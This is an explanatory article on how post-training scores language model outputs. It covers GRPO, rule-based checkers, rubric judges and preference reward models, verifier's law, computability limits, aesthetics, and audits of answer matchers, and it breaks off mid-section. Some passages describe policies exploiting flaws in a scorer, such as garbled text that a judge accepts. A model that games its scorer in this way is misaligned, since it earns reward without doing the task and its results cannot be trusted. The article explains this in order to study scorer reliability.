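# Checkable and judged properties in model training: when a program can score an output and when people must

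## How a score trains a model, and where the score comes from

In pretraining, developers adjust a large language model's parameters until it assigns high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. When prompted with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida, dated news items and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model with further training, outputs Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

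Developers call this further training post-training. Part of it is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers written by people or other models. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires a score for every answer, and some scores are harder to get than others. A short program can check whether a sum is right but not whether an essay is graceful, so for the essay developers have used people's preferences or a second model with written instructions. Most useful answers have features of both kinds, so a developer has to work out which features a program can score, which need judgement, and what training signal suits each.

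### From scores to updates

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Suppose a prompt asks the policy for the total of three costs, $1,200, $850 and $430, and the policy answers four times. The answers differ because the policy picks each token partly at random. The first and fourth give $2,480, which is correct, and the other two do not, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5. Each score lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

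advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the first and fourth answers and lowers the probability of those in the second and third. The cycle repeats over many prompts, often using the same prompts more than once.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this way of computing the advantage as part of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score in place of that estimate. It limits how far the policy moves by capping the size of each update and penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula for the case in the example,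 where a program awards 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other.

Only how an answer's score compares with the others in its group matters. An earlier edition of Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives this as the reason developers who use GRPO often sample far more answers per prompt than users of other methods. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. It also means that the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score. If all four answers are correct, the standard deviation is zero and, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out, the formula is undefined because it divides by zero. Implementations either discard such a group or add a small constant to the divisor, which leaves every advantage at zero.

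A rare success, by contrast, gets a large advantage. If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If one answer in 64 is correct, its advantage is about +7.9. The advantage is just as large when the scorer marks a wrong answer as correct, so a single scoring error on a hard prompt can have a large effect on training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement on a prompt by 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the share of attempts at that prompt that the policy gets right. The weight is 2 for a prompt the policy gets right half the time and about 10 for one it gets right 1% or 99% of the time. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it weights all prompts equally.

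The score is also a single number for the whole answer, and in the basic version every token in the answer receives the same advantage. If the first answer reached $2,480 through a clumsy, repetitive explanation, the update makes that explanation more likely along with the total. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which worked better on its two mathematics benchmarks but requires a scorer that can distinguish good steps from bad ones.

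The loop also doesn't supply answers that the policy never produces. In *DeepSeekMath*, training made the model's most common answer across many attempts correct more often, but it didn't make the model more likely to find the right answer at least once. The paper suggests that training made correct answers more frequent without improving the model's underlying abilities. This result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model in early 2024 and may not hold for larger runs.

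### Three sources of a score

The formula is the same wherever the scores come from. In *DeepSeekMath*, they came from a learned model that had been trained on rule-based checks of whether answers were correct. Developers now use three main sources of scores.

A checker is a program that decides by a fixed procedure whether an output has a given property. Lambert gives two typical cases in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*. In the first, the policy is asked for the sum of the primes below 20 and writes its final answer in a box. The checker extracts the number and compares it with 77. In the second, the policy is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. The checker runs the code on inputs with known results and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes. Some developers give partial credit when only some of the tests pass.

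Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The term comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly published recipe for post-training. Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards, but a checker does not need one true answer to compare against; many different programs can pass the same tests, for example.

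A judge is a language model that scores an output by instructions or written criteria. The criteria are often a rubric, a list of weighted points to look for. A rubric for an explanation of opportunity cost might ask whether the answer defines the term correctly, whether it gives an example, and whether a beginner could follow it. The judge rules on each point, and a formula combines the rulings into one number. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) says that rubrics make supervision easier to interpret and that developers have begun to use them where no verifiable ground truth exists. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the "verifier", which in that paper can also mean a judge. Papers use the word for both checking programs and judges, which can hide the difference between running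 a fixed procedure and asking a model for an opinion. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most rubric systems have relied on large or proprietary models to keep the opinions sound.

The remaining source is a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which of two outputs they would prefer. Training on its scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. To turn many such picks into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the first answer has score a and the second has score b, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers the first at

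P(first preferred) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%, that the person picks the first answer. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the first answer and 1.31 if they picked the second, and the larger penalty leads to a larger adjustment.

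*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The paper also allows for human error by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, so even a very wide gap predicts a choice with at most 95% confidence.

Only the gap between two scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73%. A reward model's score therefore has no built-in pass mark, whereas a checker's 1 means that the output passed a stated test. This doesn't harm training, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant added to every score. It does matter to anyone who wants to know whether an answer is good enough, because a high score shows only that people would probably choose that answer over a lower-scoring one. The score also doesn't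 show why they would choose it. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things that a single score combines, along with the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used.

### Why preferences came first, and why checkers came back

Reinforcement learning had its early successes on tasks where a program could compute the score, such as Atari games. Christiano and colleagues wanted to extend it to tasks without such a program. For example, people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but nobody knows how to define one as a function of a robot's sensor readings. In their experiments, people compared video clips one to two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip for which the researchers had no scoring formula.

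The same difficulty arose with language, on a larger scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

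OpenAI's data also help explain why checkers were not the obvious choice. Public datasets favoured tasks with automatic metrics, such as classification and question answering, but those two uses made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. These shares describe the early users of one company's test interface, and usage has surely changed since, but they show the demand a developer faced in 2022. Contractors also compared the preference-trained model with two versions of GPT-3, each trained on a large collection of public tasks, and preferred it 78% and 79% of the time. The preference signal was still noisy, since the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

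Researchers returned to checkers for mathematics and code, where problems come with known answers or tests. From 2022 on, a line of work called STaR had already trained each model on its own reasoning when that reasoning ended in a correct answer. By Lambert's account, these early methods did not scale, or they improved mathematical skill but reduced general ability, and several lines of evidence suggest that the method needed stronger base models, which became available only around 2024. OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek-R1 made the method standard practice, though reasoning models still receive a good deal of preference training.

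### One page, many properties

Some fairly ordinary requests don't fit neatly into either tasks a program can score or tasks people must judge. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, the preface to a reference book on the method, calls writing "extremely unverifiable". *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides post-training into three methods: imitation teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement against a program. This division is useful for telling methods apart, but it doesn't sort those requests either.

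A user might ask a model for a well-written one-page answer that adds the three costs from above, cites two papers, and proves that the arithmetic mean of two positive numbers is at least their geometric mean. For 2 and 8, the arithmetic mean is 5 and the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 4. In general, for positive x and y, the square (√x − √y)² cannot be negative, and expanding it gives x + y ≥ 2√(xy). The combination is artificial, but many working documents also mix figures, sources, argument and prose.

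A property is one feature of an output that a scorer can assess separately. This page has at least eight.

| Property of the page | Kind | How one would find out |
|---|---|---|
| The text fits on one page | structural | measure its length |
| The total appears as a number where the prompt asked for it | structural | search for the pattern |
| Both references resolve to existing papers | structural | look them up |
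| The total equals the sum of the three costs | semantic | add the costs |
| The proof holds for all positive x and y | semantic | follow every step |
| Each cited paper supports the claim attached to it | semantic | read the paper against the claim |
| The explanation is clear | evaluative | ask readers |
| The proof is elegant and the prose pleasant | evaluative | ask readers |

A structural property is one that a scorer can check from the form of the output, using at most a catalogue to look things up. A semantic property depends on what the output means or does. For example, a page headed "Proof" that tests the inequality only on 2 and 8 doesn't prove it. An evaluative property depends on how good people find the output. Readers may much prefer one correct proof of the inequality to another.

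These kinds do not line up neatly with the three sources of a score. The total and the support for a citation are both semantic, but a one-line program can check the total, while checking the citation requires someone or something to understand a paper. The unit to classify is therefore the property, not the task. Judging a description of the ocean seems to be a matter of taste, but a program can test whether the reply is all in lowercase, which the prompt in one of Lambert's examples also requires. Lambert blurs this distinction when contrasting the two methods, listing accuracy with clarity and helpfulness among the qualities of an economics answer that call for learned preferences. A wrong definition of opportunity cost is still wrong however many readers like it. Ouyang and colleagues already separated some of these properties when they collected ratings. Their contractors gave each output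 an overall grade from 1 to 7 and also recorded, yes or no, whether it followed an explicit constraint and whether it contained made-up information.

The choice of scorer determines which errors on the page training can correct. A checker that looks only at the total gives a 1 to any page with the right total, even if the proof is broken. A reward model that grades the page as a whole may rank a smoothly written page with a wrong total above an awkward page with the right one, if the people who made the comparisons did not check the addition. Scoring each property separately avoids both problems, provided that each has a scorer that can judge it. Whether a checker can do this depends on what it has available to compare the output against.

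## What theory says makes a property checkable

A checker needs something fixed to compare an output with, so people often say the property must be objective. "Objective" can mean that there is a fact regardless of what anyone thinks, that competent people agree, or that a procedure settles the question. These meanings are easy to confuse because all three hold in cases like the total of $1,200, $850 and $430.

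A question can have a true answer even if no procedure can settle it and people have no basis for agreeing on it. Suppose a model writes that a particular medieval merchant ate fish on the day he died. The claim is either true or false, but if no record survives, no procedure can settle it and historians have no basis for agreeing. People can also agree without a procedure. A whole audience may find a joke funny although no procedure would have picked it out beforehand, and there may be no fact about its being funny beyond how people respond. A procedure can also exist without agreement that it measures anything useful. A publisher's software may instantly identify and reject every sentence that starts with "However", even if none of the publisher's writers or readers think the rule improves the prose.

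A checker needs only a procedure for scoring outputs, and a reward model needs only enough agreement among people to make their choices predictable. A developer can therefore train a policy very effectively on a rule that nobody values.

The same care is needed with the word "verifiable". Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates information that a prompt leaves out from matters that have no fixed answer. Write H(Y) for the uncertainty about the target output, in bits, and I(X;Y) for the part of it that the prompt removes. Their ratio is what Majumdar calls the reliability ceiling:

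R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

If the uncertainty is 10 bits and the prompt removes 8, the ceiling is 0.8. If looking up a document would remove another 1.5 bits and the last 0.5 depends on who is reading, the gap of 0.2 splits into a resolvable part of 0.15 and a subjective part of 0.05. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if it has no gap, ideally verifiable if the whole gap is resolvable, and unverifiable if any of it is subjective.

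These names are a little misleading, because the definitions concern how far information determines the output, not whether anyone can check it. A program's text and input fully determine whether it ever stops, so that task has no gap, but no procedure can answer the question for every program. The merchant's last meal doesn't fit any of the classes well, because it has a fixed value that nobody can now supply.

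### Verifier's law

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei linked checking directly to training in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei starts by observing that checking an answer can take much more or much less work than producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a filled grid by looking for repeated digits. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment to propose but years to test.

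The law itself is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
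5. The result ranks solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Wei labels the first condition "objective truth" but defines it as agreement. The fourth condition comes closest to requiring a fact, since a check can track quality only if that quality exists.

Preparation can make a task much easier to check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a competition problem and a good set of tests for a coding problem. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, distinguishes two kinds of help. Privileged information, such as the answer key, is information nobody knows how to produce from the problem and the proposed answer alone. Auxiliary information, such as a written derivation, contains nothing that the problem and answer don't already determine, but it reduces the computation needed for checking. Kim says a competition problem with a short final answer is trivial to check with the key, but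 without the key, checking is almost as hard as solving the problem. A task can therefore be checkable in training, where the developer has the key, but not when a user asks a new question.

Nobody could test whether doubling a task's verifiability doubles the ease of training on it, as "proportional" literally implies, because Wei gives no unit for either quantity and no way to combine the five conditions into one number. The main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But Wei also says that benchmarks failing any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Counterexamples are also hard to establish, because the law covers only solvable tasks and any task that AI has not solved may turn out to be unsolvable.

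Tasks that are equally easy to check can also differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. According to *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, these were under 10% of the problems the company had given its system. Proofs of the others would be checked the same way, so ease of checking doesn't explain which problems the system solved.

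If every answer in a group fails, the policy learns nothing from that group. With 64 attempts per prompt, a policy that succeeds 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success, while one that succeeds 0.01% of the time has a 0.6% chance. In the second case, even a perfect checker would almost never have a correct answer to reward.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough test of whether some kinds of task benefit more from checking. In it, 37 language models solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged one another's answers. The paper measures verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers a judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were larger for sudoku, 3-SAT (a logic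 puzzle described below) and two sets of mathematics problems than for questions that depend on factual knowledge. To check a factual answer, a judge needs much the same knowledge as the model that gave it.

This supports the direction of Wei's claim, though Lu and colleagues filtered finished answers and did not train on the verdicts. Matrix multiplication has a well-known shortcut for checking, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, although Lu and colleagues list it among the tasks without one. To test whether A times B equals C, a program picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes far fewer steps than multiplying the matrices again and rarely misses an error if repeated a few times. Whether checking is easier than solving can therefore depend on whether someone has found a good check.

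A wide gap between the effort of solving a task and the effort of verifying the answer can just mean that solving is hard. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls models needed to find answers on the web and to verify them, and the gap grew as tasks got harder. Verifier's law is a useful rule of thumb for where reinforcement learning has a usable signal, but it doesn't predict how fast a policy will learn from it.

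### Problems with quick checks

Computer scientists have a precise version of "easy to check". In 3-SAT, the input is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. Take two clauses:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)

Setting a and c to true satisfies both. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to try. But a program can check a given assignment against 1,000 clauses with at most 3,000 look-ups.

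The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check within the same kind of limit, such as an assignment of values that satisfies a 3-SAT formula. The definition doesn't require a certificate for "no", and nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a 3-SAT formula has no solution. Software has a similar imbalance, since a single input can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none.

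Every problem in P is also in NP, and most theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons: many people have failed to find a fast method for problems like 3-SAT, and a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The post notes that neither reason is a proof.

The exponential time hypothesis, a related belief, held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a new algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. This made no practical difference to solving 3-SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying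 every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

Complexity classes such as P and NP describe how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with input size, so they don't show how hard a typical prompt is. If P equalled NP, a program could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) points out that AI systems now find many proofs even though no one has shown that P equals NP.

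### Rice's theorem and the ways round it

There are properties that no checker can decide, however long it runs. In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. As an example, suppose a program D could decide, for every program, whether it returns the sum of the numbers it receives. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w, ignores the result, and then returns the sum of the numbers it has received. This new program returns correct sums if M stops on w, but never returns anything if M runs forever. D's output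 for the new program would therefore show whether M stops on w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every M and w, so D cannot exist.

The same construction works for other properties. But if a program that never returns anything has the property, the new program has to end by imitating one that lacks it.

Rice's theorem applies when the output is itself a program and the question concerns its behaviour. The usual summary, "semantic properties are undecidable", is too broad, because the total on the one-page answer is a semantic property and a one-line program checks it. Even for programs, the theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. Developers avoid the problem by accepting checkers that don't meet that standard.

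One way to check a program is to run it on chosen inputs. Computer Things, a programming newsletter, notes that comparing two functions on some inputs shows only that they agree on those inputs, which are usually a tiny fraction of the total. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A program that is wrong only on untested inputs will therefore pass, which is a false positive.

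Another option is to restrict what the author may write. If a language allows only loops with a limit fixed in advance, every program in it stops. Other questions about these programs can remain undecidable, such as whether two of them always give the same result. Many websites similarly accept a simple markup language from users instead of HTML, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary HTML is harmless.

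The author can also supply a proof along with the program. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in 1997, the sender attaches a proof that the program obeys a stated safety policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding the proof may take great ingenuity, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows a rule. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a related result for tools that examine programs without running them, showing that when there are infinitely many possible statements about a program, finding true ones is strictly harder than checking a given statement.

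*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every sufficiently complex case that complies with a policy. It concludes that each case should come with its own certificate. A checker that accepts only programs that come with a valid proof will reject some correct programs, but it will not accept an incorrect one.

### What the specification leaves out

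"Incorrect" here means incorrect by the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof that it does would be sound. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, but the proof checker can't detect this omission because it compares the program only with the specification.

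Even when a formal proof is done carefully, a person must still compare what the computer checked with what people wanted to know. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis came with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Szeider read the statement that Lean had checked and found that its bound is weaker than the one in the paper's theorem, but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

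In one of Wei's examples, building a site like Instagram takes engineers years, but any layperson can quickly check that it works. The check is easy only if "works" means what a visitor can see, a specification that Wei doesn't state. A layperson can see that photos load and messages arrive, but not whether the site leaks passwords or will survive ten times as many users.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automating a task used to require people to write it out in detail, but now it is enough that they can afford to verify the result. Nobody has to specify how to fold a protein or find a proof anymore. However, automatic checking still requires someone to specify what counts as success, which is the hard part for many properties.

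### The argument over generation and verification

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that NP is not good evidence that checking is generally easier than producing. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the inference is close to circular. As a counterexample, the post notes that writing a program that stops is trivial, but no procedure can check, for every program, whether it stops.

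One commenter replied that the difficulty in this example comes entirely from borderline cases. Making a pile of sand more than six inches tall is easy, and so is checking a twelve-inch pile. Only a pile of 6.0000001 inches needs precise instruments, and the person who ordered it can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a client who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Another commenter added that whoever writes the program should have to supply a proof with it.

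The author answered that the difficulty arises when a verifier must handle any input, including inputs from an adversary trying to fool it. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure. The commenter accepted the point about software but thought it mattered less than it seemed. A security flaw can be very hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out, so one AI system could look for flaws in another's work and people could check what it reports. A third participant objected that finding and fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none remain.

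Much of the disagreement is about whether the verifier may leave some outputs undecided. In reinforcement learning it may, because a scorer can give zero to anything it cannot confirm, although this produces some false negatives. It doesn't prevent false positives, where the scorer accepts an incorrect output. Training makes whatever the scorer accepts more likely, so if the policy happens upon a flaw in the scorer, the update reinforces outputs that exploit it. The policy can therefore act like an adversary without any intention to deceive. Later experiments measure how much such errors affect learning.

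### Taste, rules and examples

A program cannot check that a proof is elegant because nobody can write a specification of elegance, which is a different obstacle from those above. Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that such a specification is impossible.

Sibley distinguishes two kinds of remark about works of art. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can see that a painting uses pale colours, but seeing that it is delicate or balanced takes taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things, not a personal liking. Delicacy depends on features anyone can see, since a vase may be delicate because of its pale colour and its curve. But no list of such features guarantees delicacy. However fully someone described the vase's colour, shape and other visible features, a listener could still sensibly wonder whether it was delicate.

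Many ordinary concepts lack strict definitions, so Sibley has to show that aesthetic ones are different. Unlike "square", "intelligent" has no exact conditions, but being good at chess can count only in favour of it, and nobody could deny that the word applies to someone with enough such abilities. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something such as fraud defeats it. "Delicate" lacks even these looser conditions. Slimness, pale colour and gentle curves are typical of delicate things but equally typical of insipid ones, and the colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another.

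Sibley allows that plain features can rule out an aesthetic term. For example, a painting of only a few pale bars on a pale ground cannot be garish. If this is right, a checker may be able to reject an output for lacking an evaluative property but not confirm that it has one. It could mark down a ten-page proof of the inequality between the two means as inelegant, but no measurement of a three-line proof would show that it is elegant. Sibley's claim is not a theorem like Rice's, because it rests on examples and on how people use words. It covers typical aesthetic terms, and he concedes some exceptions, such as a description of a face so grim that "ugly" must apply.

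*Aesthetic Realism And Metaphor* (2009) treats Sibley's distinction as a case for realism about aesthetic features, the view that there are aesthetic facts. Sibley holds that people learn aesthetic terms from examples, with the help of comparisons, metaphors and gestures. He imagines a man without taste who studies many cases, works out generalisations and often says the right thing. Sibley writes that this man would only be guessing, and that a slight change in an object could ruin his calculations without warning.

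Sibley's description of the man fits a reward model reasonably well. Sibley objects that the man has not seen the delicacy, but that need not matter to a developer who only wants accurate scores. The developer should still worry that the man's method is fragile, because training moves the policy's outputs away from the examples the reward model learned from.

A reward model is a program that gives every output a definite score, so in one sense it turns taste into a procedure. But nobody can read that procedure as a set of conditions or show in advance that it will score a new case correctly. Conversely, a prime number can be defined in one line, but a model would have great difficulty learning to recognise 900-digit primes from labelled examples.

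The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a different reason why people cannot state what they know. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that people can pick a familiar face out of a thousand without being able to say how. The police could still draw out much of this knowledge by having witnesses choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Developers do something similar when they ask people to choose between two answers instead of describing a good one. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi noted that cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall. A rule from physics specifies how sharply they must turn at a given speed and tilt, but few cyclists know it, and knowing it would not teach anyone to ride.

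There is a rule for cycling that the cyclist happens not to know, whereas Sibley thinks there is no rule to state for delicacy. An annotator's inability to explain a choice is therefore weak evidence that nobody could write the criterion down. Researchers have tried to recover such criteria from people's choices, and a later section reports their results.

Without a rule, a developer has to rely on agreement and decide whose agreement counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, Immanuel Kant held that a judgement of taste must be both subjective and universal. It rests on a person's own response, but the person making it claims that everyone should agree. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume had earlier proposed a more practical standard, the joint verdict of good judges. Such judges have sound sense, fine perception and practice, have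 compared many works and are free of prejudice.

Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to show that good judges can be right when others doubt them. Two men taste a cask of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Most judgements of taste can't be confirmed by evidence of this kind. But Hume argues that whether a critic is practised or prejudiced is a question of fact, so we can assess the judges even when we can't check their verdicts. He also accepts that good judges will differ by age and temperament; a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. By this standard, a reward model trained on comparisons from whoever was available predicts the wrong people's choices. Even one trained on comparisons from excellent judges would have to average over some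 differences that no further evidence could remove.

None of these arguments contains a quantity that a developer could use, and only measurement can supply one. Rice's theorem implies that any finite set of tests will pass some wrong programs, but whether a typical set passes one in a thousand or one in five depends on the tests and on the programs that models write. Sibley's argument applies to elegance, but it doesn't establish how often readers choose an answer for its elegance rather than for a correct total or an accurate citation.

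## Audits of automatic checks on answers and code

To find out how often a checker is wrong, researchers run it on a set of outputs and have a more careful scorer, usually a person or a strong model, judge the same outputs. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that have the property, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of outputs with the property that the checker accepts, so false negatives lower it. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and a checker accepts 72 of those along with 3 wrong ones, its precision is 72/75, or 96%, and its recall is 72/80, or 90%.

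### Final answers

The simplest checker recomputes the answer, as a program can do for the total of the three costs. This works whenever the developer can write a program that solves the problem. No such program exists for most competition mathematics, so the checker compares the policy's final answer with an answer key.

A character-by-character comparison would reject 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2, so matching programs strip the formatting, turn both answers into mathematical expressions and test whether they are equivalent, for example by checking whether their difference simplifies to zero. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can always tell whether an expression built from common functions such as sine, the exponential and absolute value equals zero. But matchers usually fail for simpler reasons, such as having no rule for converting 3 hours to 180 minutes or for treating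 0.5π and 90° as the same angle in a geometry problem.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives those two examples and measures how often such failures happen. The researchers collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics datasets that developers use for reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer agreed with the key. Its decisions closely matched people's on a sample of 1,000. They then ran three popular matchers on the answers from one of the stronger models. All three had a precision above 99%, but their recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on a difficult dataset. On a separate set of science questions, one matcher accepted only 47% of the correct answers.

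Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that these models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to compare. A matcher that looks reliable in tests on a weak model may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as the model being trained improves.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report an error rate that looks much higher. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem in a large mathematics dataset four times and kept the 226,000 answers that a matcher rejected even though they were in the required box. Two language models re-examined these and agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual check of 200 such cases found that the two models were wrong about one. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and by differences in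 notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, not of all answers as stated in the paper's abstract. It is compatible with the 86% recall in the other study. If 82 of 100 answers are correct and a matcher misses 14% of those, it rejects 11 or 12 correct answers along with the 18 wrong ones, so about 39% of its rejections are errors.

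False negatives matter most on hard prompts, because the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer scores zero. Xu and colleagues re-examined answers from early in a training run with eight attempts per prompt. The matcher had marked all eight attempts wrong for 50% of prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%. About 15% of prompts therefore had at least one correct answer that the policy could have learned from.

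An answer can also match the key even when the reasoning is wrong. If a policy simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, it gets 1/4, which is correct. The checker scores only the final answer, so it gives this a 1. The 99% precision above doesn't cover this kind of error, because GPT-4o also compared only final answers.

Checking only the final answer rewards more lucky guesses when there are few possible answers. If a policy properly solves a multiple-choice question with four options in 1% of its attempts and guesses in the rest, about 26 of 100 attempts earn a reward, but only one contains a sound solution. If the answer is an integer from 0 to 999, guessing adds only about 0.1 successes per 100 attempts. A larger range doesn't help against a faulty method that reliably gives the right number, such as guessing a general formula from its first few cases.

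One way to reduce false negatives is to have a judge recheck the answers that a matcher rejects. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, this raised recall by about 3 percentage points and kept precision above 98%. However, audits like these measure errors on a fixed set of outputs from models that weren't trained against the scorer. Suppose a judge accepts a certain string of garbled text, and one output in 10,000 contains it. An audit of 8,000 outputs could easily include none. Training against the judge would make the string more common, and the judge's precision would collapse. An audit can't estimate the error rate after such a change, so a later section covers experiments that train policies against faulty scorers.

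### Length and format

Checks on the form of a text are the least prone to error, because the rule is almost identical to the property it checks. IFEval, a benchmark that Google researchers published in 2023, has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The instructions are of 25 kinds, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword at least three times.

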